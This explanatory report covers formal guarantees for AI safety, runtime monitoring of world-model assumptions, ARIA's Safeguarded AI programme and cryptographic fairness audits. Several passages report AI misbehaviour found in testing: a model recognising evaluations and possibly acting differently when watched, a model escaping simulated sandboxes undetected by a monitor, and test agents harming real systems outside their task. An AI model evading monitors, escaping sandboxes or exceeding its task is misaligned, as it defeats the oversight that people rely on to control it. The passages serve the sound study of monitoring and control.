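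For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, by comparing each one with every protein on the cells' surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and showing this doesn't require simulating a body. The check would reject some useful gene therapies and would need reliable predictions about proteins. It also wouldn't cover DNA that someone inserts into cells by other means, which is one of Dickson's examples.

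Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, defends a simpler safeguard in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This safeguard needs no model of the body, because the board makes the biological judgements and a program can compare two sequences exactly.

An over-approximated range that is wide enough to be safe may be too wide to be useful. If the hospital wanted to cover patients who eliminate as little as 5% of the drug a day, the largest daily dose it could prove safe would be 5 mg, because 0.95 × 100 + 5 = 100. That might be too little to treat anyone. Hatfield-Dodds expects this problem to be general and called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another commenter objected to the further charge that the whole approach was "vaporware", because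 the approach was less than a year old and many funded projects were going to test it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of actions a person might take and proving that the system meets its specification for every one. This avoids predicting what the person will do, but the proof may then fail, as it did in the aircraft benchmark when the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration.

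Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, and Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to a good deal of protection. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. That criticism of the broader claims is fair, but a proof about a power grid is valuable even if nobody ever produces one about a chatbot.

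The two sides disagree less about certainty than they seem to. Dickson says the advocates hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so the framework doesn't depend on a zero rate. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a large model has far too many weights for verification tools. Ammann agrees, but points out that the proof is about the effects of the model's output, not its weights.

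Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This second argument is weaker, because a plan has to succeed along only one path, and the AI can correct it along the way, while a safety guarantee has to cover every path.

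Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models of the physical world, and events so far have supported this. The large proofs that AI has produced since then, such as those for 123 software libraries and the Riemann hypothesis, concern software and mathematics, where the definitions are exact.

### Falling back to a safe controller

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to last for short periods at best. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simpler system is ready to take over. The black-box simplex architecture uses an advanced controller to run the system and keeps a cautious baseline controller as a backup. Before each step, the verifier only has to establish that the baseline controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe.

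The hospital's baseline could be to stop giving the drug. A blood test before each dose estimates how much is left in the body, and the patient gets the next 40 mg only if the result is at most 60 mg. The total can then never exceed 100 mg, because each dose raises it to at most that amount and it only falls between doses. The patient with failing kidneys would have 32 mg left before the second dose, 57.6 mg before the third and about 78 mg before the fourth, so the hospital would withhold the fourth dose.

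This argument works for any rate of elimination, including rates that the original world model ruled out. It does depend on accurate blood tests and on being able to withhold the drug safely. Some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't simply be switched off while the car is moving.

### Five ways the assumptions fail

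Wang and colleagues follow errors through six stages: observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, predicts a clear path, chooses it, and can't stop in time. These stages show where in the system an error occurs. The causes below explain why the system's assumptions were wrong, and each calls for a different remedy.

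**Inputs outside the modelled range.** On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. It had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and changed their software (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026).

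Waymo's engineers presumably planned for construction zones, which are a familiar hazard. But workers can arrange cones, signs and vehicles in countless ways, and a fix for the layouts that caused trouble in spring may not cover the ones that appear in autumn. Adding more cases to the world model helps, and so does giving the car a cautious response to any layout it can't classify. Alternatively, the cars may have failed to detect the closures, in which case the fault was in their data and not in the range of situations they could handle.

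**False data.** A correct program can do harm if it receives false inputs, as when a false size in a file's header crashed lean-zip. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses one row of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip, and other programs may then use the corrupted values.

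Duplicate measurements reduce this risk. If two sensors each give a false reading one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will be wrong at once only one time in a million. But independence is a strong assumption. Fog can blind two cameras at once, so a car with one camera gains more from adding radar than from adding a second camera.

A system that meets its specification can still misbehave because people adapt to it. ChatGPT's users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Suppose that 3% of a shop's customers said last year that their parcel never arrived, and the shop concludes that its refund agent can safely refund all of them without asking for evidence. Once people hear about this, many more will make the claim. The shop's model of its customers was accurate when it was built, but the refund policy made it inaccurate by changing how they behave.

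The shop needs a limit that holds whatever customers do, such as a weekly cap on total refunds made without evidence. More data about last year's customers wouldn't solve this problem. The cap would sometimes make honest customers wait for a person to review their claims.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new AI models before their release, has found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

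This weakens the statistical guarantee from an earlier section, in which 300 clean runs put an upper limit of about 1% on an agent's failure rate. If the agent suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 12 would show how it behaves without that suspicion. Twelve clean runs put the upper limit at about 22%. Good results are therefore weaker evidence, but the 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better. A model can raise the possibility of a test without changing what it does.

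More realistic tests can help, as can checks that work whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. For example, a program that rejects any refund above the amount paid will do so both in tests and in ordinary use.

A system that passed its checks can misbehave later because the system or its surroundings have changed. When a change to Anthropic's service triggered a compiler bug in 2025, users who had tested Claude Haiku 3.5 a month earlier had evidence about a system that was no longer running. Surroundings change when, for example, a hospital starts admitting older patients with weaker kidneys. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations itself, so they recommend assuming that conditions will shift. One of their remedies is to give each approval an expiry date. If nobody has verified the system again by then, it shuts down or switches to a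 safe mode.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A hospital can discover that its world model is wrong before a patient is harmed. Under the original model, between 16 and 24 mg of the first 40 mg dose should be left a day later, but the patient with failing kidneys would have 32 mg left. A blood test before the second dose would contradict the model two days before the dangerous fourth dose.

This is runtime monitoring of assumptions. It differs from the runtime checks in an earlier section, which test the system's outputs, because it tests whether the observations are consistent with the world model. Engineers first have to work out what each assumption predicts:

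| Assumption | Observation that would contradict it | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients eliminate 40–60% of the drug a day | More than 24 mg or less than 16 mg is left after one day | Withhold the next dose and call a doctor |
| The sensors are accurate | Two sensors differ by more than their known error | Act as though the quantity were unknown |
| The freeway ahead is open | Cones block a lane, or a patrol car is holding back traffic | Slow down, keep behind the patrol car and ask a remote operator |
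| Customers behave as they did last year | Claims of missing parcels jump from 3% to 10% | Send these claims to staff |
| The software is the version that engineers verified | Its hash has changed | Return to the verified version |

Dalrymple and colleagues propose two specifications for self-driving cars. The full one applies in the situations that the world model covers. If a monitor predicts that the car is about to leave those situations, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core safety rules, whose proof needs weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The backup has to take over early enough, because a car that notices a closure only after entering it may have no safe way out, and stopping in a freeway lane can be dangerous too.

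A good monitor can do more for safety than a stronger proof. In the earlier calculation, the chance of harm was at most about one in a hundred. If a monitor catches 99% of the cases where the world model is wrong, and the backup always works, this bound falls to about one in 10,000. The guarantees depend on the world model being right, so even someone who believes in them has reason to monitor for cases where it is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but remarks that it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee, which would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

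Frequent false alarms would make the system less useful. If the same monitor also raised an alarm in 5% of cases where the world model was right, about five in six alarms would be false. People might start to ignore the alarms, or a car might spend much of its time in backup mode.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents should update their world models as they work and recalculate how far each guarantee still holds. In one example, a delivery robot in a warehouse learns to use a main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The robot's model predicts the shortcut is safe but has no data about the forklifts there. A verifier that tracks where the data came from would mark the route as uncertified.

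In another of Delgrange's examples, a blocked corridor makes part of the robot's specification impossible to satisfy, so a language model revises the specification and submits the new version for verification. Changing the specification is riskier than updating the world model. A blocked corridor justifies changing the route but not relaxing the rule against collisions, so a person should approve any change to the safety rules. Delgrange presents these ideas as a research agenda.

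Monitoring is harder when the system may try to avoid it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor reviewed the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The paper also reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

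One of AISI's own assumptions also failed that year, when it gave agents internet access to test their hacking abilities. In a few runs, the agents took action against real people and systems outside the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI had resumed most of its testing by October.

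### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI was supposed to come from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at the British funding agency ARIA. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper would check the AI's proposals against a world model and a specification before they took effect. ARIA's funding page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended applications. ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper.

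ARIA cancelled that grant in 2025, while it was still choosing the recipient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the specialised team was meant to develop. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the grant.

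The programme instead expanded its work on tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, which any capable AI could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Dalrymple gave two reasons for choosing such applications: results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI changes society soon, and people will need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects.

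The revised plan of May 2026 moved the £18 million to these tools, partly because Ammann considers it less likely that countries will agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that the method works. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

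ARIA's new plan starts with software, the kind of system for which Dickson's objections matter least, though ARIA didn't say that the world had proved too hard to model. Software has exact definitions, and Dickson also expects verification of code to be worthwhile. Physical systems remain a later goal. For these, the plan describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers all three together. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, the plan suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

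The programme's current call for proposals asks teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and to state their assumptions about attackers. A separate group then attacks each verified system and may find attacks that those assumptions left out.

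## Specifying and proving effects on people

Security software has an advantage as a subject for proof because nearly everyone agrees that a break-in is bad. People agree much less about what it means for a lending model or a social media feed to treat them well. Still, some requirements for treating people well can be written as exactly as a limit on refunds, and a company can prove that its model meets a few of them while keeping the model secret.

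### Fairness properties that conflict

Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. A regulator might ask the bank to keep the model's error rates similar across groups. The usual measures are precision (the share of flagged applicants who would default), the false-negative rate (the share of defaulters the model misses), and the false-positive rate (the share of non-defaulters the model flags).

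Statistical parity ignores whether anyone repays and compares only how often the model flags each group:

|P(flagged, given group A) − P(flagged, given group B)| ≤ δ

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb in American employment law. If a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate, that counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7, so it fails the rule.

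Individual fairness requires the same decision for similar applicants. A bank may also have a written rule, such as never lending more than four times a customer's income. A runtime check can enforce that rule on every loan.

The group measures can conflict even when nobody has done anything wrong. Take 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and a model with the same precision and the same share of missed cases in both:

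| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Missed cases | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable customer from group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one from group B. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova gives the equation behind this:

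FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that would default, PPV is the precision, FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR is the false-positive rate. If p differs between two groups and the model makes some mistakes, PPV, FNR and FPR can't all be the same for both. The bank could equalize the false-positive rates by flagging 160 reliable customers in group B instead of 40, but precision for that group would fall to 50%.

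Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had equal precision for both groups and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

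How much this matters in practice depends on the numbers. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting measures at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that relaxing the measures slightly doesn't remove the conflict, but its bound also explains why the conflict can be small. For a calibrated risk score, people with the same outcome must get different average scores in the two groups, and the gap is at least

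(difference in base rates) × (average error of the score)

where the gap is a weighted average over people who default and people who don't. If scores are off by 0.4 on average, base rates of 50% and 20% force a gap of 0.12. Base rates of 50% and 45% force a gap of only 0.02, which many regulators would probably tolerate.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A bank that satisfies one of these properties may want to prove it without publishing its model. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, attach a personal certificate to each decision. For a customer x* and a classifier f, the certificate gives a distance ε for which

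∀x (d(x, x*) ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x*))

This looks like the stability property for images, except that the distance d ignores sensitive features such as race. To find ε, the bank sets the sensitive features to each possible value in turn, measures how far the customer is from the nearest input with a different decision, and takes the smallest distance.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with an income of at least £30,000, but requires £40,000 from members of one group. A customer with £45,000 is £15,000 above one threshold and £5,000 above the other, so the certificate covers income changes of less than £5,000. A customer with £35,000 can't get a certificate, because the decision depends on the group. However, a customer with £60,000 gets a certificate covering changes of less than £20,000, even though the bank openly discriminates. The certificates protect the people who hold them, but a regulator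 would have to know who failed to get one to judge the bank.

Someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between customers. If the measure includes postcode, and the two groups live in different postcodes, two otherwise identical customers no longer count as "similar", and the bank can treat them differently.

On a standard German credit dataset, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB. But the networks had only around 100 parameters, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

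*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids that growth by using the linear relaxations from the section on networks. The prover searches for suitable straight lines outside the cryptographic proof, where computation is faster, and then proves only that the lines are valid. For the upper bound on a ReLU unit, checking the line's two endpoints is enough. The paper's system, PANDA, took 226 seconds to prove a robustness property of a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2.9 million parameters, and checking the proof took under 10 seconds. The only fairness benchmark used a tiny network, on which PANDA took about half as long as FairProof.

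Because PANDA's method is incomplete, a bank may fail to get a proof for a customer whom its model treats fairly. The proof also covers the integer version of the model. The published implementation leaves out the steps that hide the weights, which Zhong and colleagues estimate would add only a small constant factor to the proving time.

The obvious way to prove group fairness is to prove the model's answer for each person in a test set. One earlier scheme cut the number of proofs from a million to 7,600, but *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it would still take 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. *FairZK* instead calculates an upper bound on the difference between groups, without running the model on anyone. It uses the model's weights and a few published statistics: how far apart the groups' averages are for each feature, and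 how widely people vary around them. A proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. The bound is looser, however, so some fair models will look worse than they are.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general protocol, ZkAudit. The developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer computes it and publishes the result with a proof.

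| Audit | Tested on | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does an item rank lower than the model implies? (to within 5 percentage points) | Film recommendations | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film recommendations | $10.59 |
| How are demographic groups represented in the training data? | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs had been different? | Film recommendations | $8,456 |

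The finer ranking audit takes 25 times as many samples as the coarse one. The last audit takes a lot of computation because the developer has to prove two training runs. The test measured how much computation the audits need, but it used data on flowers, which have no demographic groups. An auditor of a real system would need a reliable way to assign people to groups.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge audits suit occasional checks by parties who want to trust only the cryptography. It also concludes that a system that makes decisions continuously is better audited by proving a sample of them, or with trusted hardware if the parties accept it.

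### The choice of data

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated data, and the problem extends well beyond their system. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on data its developer already knew, yet behave very differently on fresh data from the same population. The remedy is for the auditor to draw fresh, independent data after the developer has committed to the model, and to do so for every audit, because each one can reveal the data it used.

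*OATH* (2024) audits answers that the company gave its customers, which leaves the company much less freedom to choose convenient cases. The number of answers to check stays roughly constant as the service grows.

Fairness measures can also mislead when they are computed on honestly reported data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study that resampled hiring data until both groups had the same base rate. Traditional measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. In lending, the false-positive rate depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which the bank never learns because it didn't lend to them. A proof about that rate has to rely on an estimate or on an experiment in which the bank lends to some people it would normally refuse.

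### Proving that a feed followed its algorithm

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published the code that selects and orders posts in its "For You" feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that models learn the ranking from data about users' past behavior, so the code doesn't directly specify it. Twitter released neither the models nor the data.

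In April, Kang and three colleagues showed how Twitter could fill part of this gap. The company would commit to its ranking model and prove what score the model gave a particular post for a particular user. A user who suspected that Twitter was suppressing a post could request proofs for that post and for those in the feed. If the missing post scored higher, something other than the model must have kept it out.

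Chen et al. (2024) generated proofs for Twitter's model, which has 48.1 million parameters. Proving one post's score took 358.7 seconds on a 32-thread server, and the resulting 6.8 KB proof took 22 milliseconds to check. At that speed, proving the scores of 50 posts would take five hours, so the method suits disputes better than everyday browsing. The proof also doesn't cover the earlier stage that picks candidate posts from the millions available. Kang and colleagues suggest that other cryptographic tools could cover such stages.

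A third party could also inspect the committed model, which matters because a model that promoted the angriest posts would get equally valid proofs.

Avni and colleagues include recommendations among their three working examples of proof-carrying output, where an answer comes with a proof that it follows a published rule. A rule about paid content, for example, could be

∀i ≤ 20 (paid(i) → labelled(i))

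meaning that if any of the first 20 posts is an advertisement, it carries a label. The proof can't show whether someone secretly paid the author of post 7, or what an evening of scrolling did to the reader.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

People respond to predictions, whereas a drug dose doesn't change because a model has predicted it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that these responses made accurate economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how machine learning researchers have taken up the subject. A video platform that predicts you'll like a video shows it to you prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic app that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

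They write the outcome as a function of the published prediction:

y = R(ŷ)

A prediction ŷ comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), where R(ŷ) is the outcome once ŷ is announced. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a prediction exists whenever R is continuous and both the prediction and the outcome lie between 0 and 1. The graph of R then crosses the unit square from left to right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome.

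Suppose a school predicts each pupil's chance of passing an exam. To make the best use of its tutors, it helps only pupils whose predicted chance is at least 50%. Among otherwise identical pupils, 80% pass with help and 30% pass without it.

If the school predicts that 30% of pupils will pass, they get no help and 30% pass. If it predicts 80%, they get help and 80% pass. Both predictions are perfectly accurate, so a specification that requires accuracy permits either. A school that starts with 30% will never learn from its own data that it made a mistake, because every year's results confirm the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it best fits the data it brings about, and compare such models to echo chambers.

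Now let the school help the pupils with a predicted chance below 50% instead. A prediction of 30% leads to 80% passing, and a prediction of 80% leads to 30%. No single number comes true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can still match outcomes on average if it may choose at random. Here the school could predict 49% for two fifths of the pupils and 50% for the rest. The first group would get help, and the overall pass rate would be

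0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

The theorem covers any response to the prediction, including sudden jumps, and the algorithm learns from a reasonable amount of data. The theorem assumes that people respond in the same way each time and that the prediction changes their outcomes but not the features it was based on. So Morgenstern was wrong about accuracy in this limited sense. But Perdomo also shows that such a predictor can explain none of the variation in outcomes, and can even have the largest error of all the alternatives when each is measured against the outcomes it leads to. For example, the school's predictions of 49% and 50% are right on average but don't help predict how any particular pupil will do.

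A better specification would set a target for the pass rate itself. The school would then need evidence about R, for example from helping a randomly chosen group of pupils.

People's responses to a classifier don't always make matters worse. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Jung and colleagues about people who decide whether to obey a law based partly on how a classifier will treat them. If the evidence about individuals has the same distribution in both groups, the classifier that produces the most compliance also has equal error rates across the groups.

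### Several systems, and harms that appear late

Certifying one model may provide little assurance about a decision that passes through several. Suppose a program that screens job applications accepts 40% of group A and 34% of group B, a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. A second program scores video interviews and accepts the same percentages of each group's remaining applicants. Overall, 16% of group A and 11.6% of group B get through, a ratio of 0.72, so the combined process violates the rule even though each program satisfies it.

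*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that general-purpose language models can't be made rigorously fair. One reason it gives is that combining fair components doesn't guarantee a fair system. Another is that the same model is used to read CVs, draft emails and write software, for populations that call for different definitions of fairness. A hiring company can define its own applicant population and test its whole hiring process, including the language model, but the model's developer can't do this in advance for every customer.

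Timing causes a similar problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that fairness interventions can have delayed effects that change the population itself. If a bank lowers its threshold to equalize approvals, an audit on the day of the decision can't show which of the new borrowers will buy homes and which will default and find it harder to borrow for years.

A limit on harm "relative to doing nothing" requires comparing people who used a system with people who didn't, which a company could do with enough time. For social media, this comparison is difficult even in a randomized trial, because people who stay off a platform can still be affected by friends who use it. People who agree on the data may also disagree about whether it shows harm, such as whether a feed that makes users angrier about politics is damaging them or informing them.

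### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Somebody has to choose the δ in a specification. Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, which now concentrates on verification tools, treats this choice as a research problem. The research questions are how people affected by a system can deliberate about acceptable risks, and how to combine their preferences when those preferences are only partly known.

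When groups disagree about acceptable risk, the limit in a specification depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose three groups will accept 1, 2 and 10 serious side effects per 10,000 patients. The average is about 4.3 and the median is 2. If the third group exaggerates and says 40, the average rises to about 14.3 while the median stays at 2, which is a good reason to prefer the median. But if the first group is the patients and the other two would profit from the drug, the median gives the patients only one vote in three, even though they bear all the risk. A proof assistant cannot determine which groups should be included.

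Ammann also asks how one institution could rely on another's proof. A regulator has to know, for example, that a proof about a medical device covers the version on sale. The cryptographic tools from earlier sections can help, but Ammann expects that adapting them to the scale of the problem will take more work.

The plan's third concern is accountability, including people's ability to contest what a system does. If a benefits office refuses a claim and supplies a valid proof that it applied the published rule, the claimant can still argue that the office had the wrong facts or that the rule is unjust. An appeals body that could only recheck the proof would reject every appeal, so it needs the power to change the specification. In an earlier call, the programme that Ammann directs invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on governing such systems through representative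 processes.

### Whether formalization removes the context

Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness research tends to study the model and leave out the people who use it. In court, for instance, a judge sees a defendant's risk score and then decides whether to jail them. Suppose the score falsely flags 10% of defendants in each group, but judges disregard half of the false flags for one group and none for the other. The false-flag rates are equal, but false flags send 5% of defendants in the first group to jail and 10% in the second.

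They also argue that fairness is partly about procedure, depends on context and remains open to dispute, so no mathematical definition can capture its full meaning. They warn that a definition suited to one setting can fail in another, and that a technology can change the values of the institution that adopts it. A court that gets a score for the risk of reoffending may come to care more about that risk than about rehabilitation, because it has no score for rehabilitation.

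*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues, by contrast, that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A human decision-maker can discriminate without anyone being able to show it, and perhaps without knowing it themselves. An algorithm must have a stated objective, and investigators can run it on altered cases to see what changes. Courts faced the trade-off between precision and false positives before anyone wrote an equation for it, but the equation made the trade-off explicit enough to debate.

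That reply is persuasive where the specification is public and someone has the power to revise it. If a company keeps its model secret and has a certificate only for a measure it picked, outsiders can scrutinize very little, however sound the cryptography. The positions are also closer than they seem, because Selbst and colleagues accept abstraction but ask engineers to include the judge, the defendant and the court within its boundary, and to pay attention to the design process. For the court, this would mean measuring error rates in the judges' decisions as well as in the scores.

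### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, specify which of the conflicting fairness measures to use, or require formal proof.

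These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards meant to spell out the details fell behind, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Its amendments give December 2, 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

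The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state a property such as stability, define the range of inputs and select a suitable technique. The standard is voluntary, and developers still have to decide how much robustness is enough.

Aviation has the longest experience. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, has let developers use formal proofs in place of some tests. Machine learning fits the main standard badly, because engineers are supposed to trace every piece of code to a requirement and nobody can do this for a model's individual weights. In its 2024 guidance for systems that assist or work alongside people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, and to show that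 it generalizes and stays stable within them. The agency had already studied formal methods for this purpose with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Such conditions are easier to define for a bearing than for people, because its loads, speeds and temperatures have known ranges and its behaviour doesn't change in response to the estimate.
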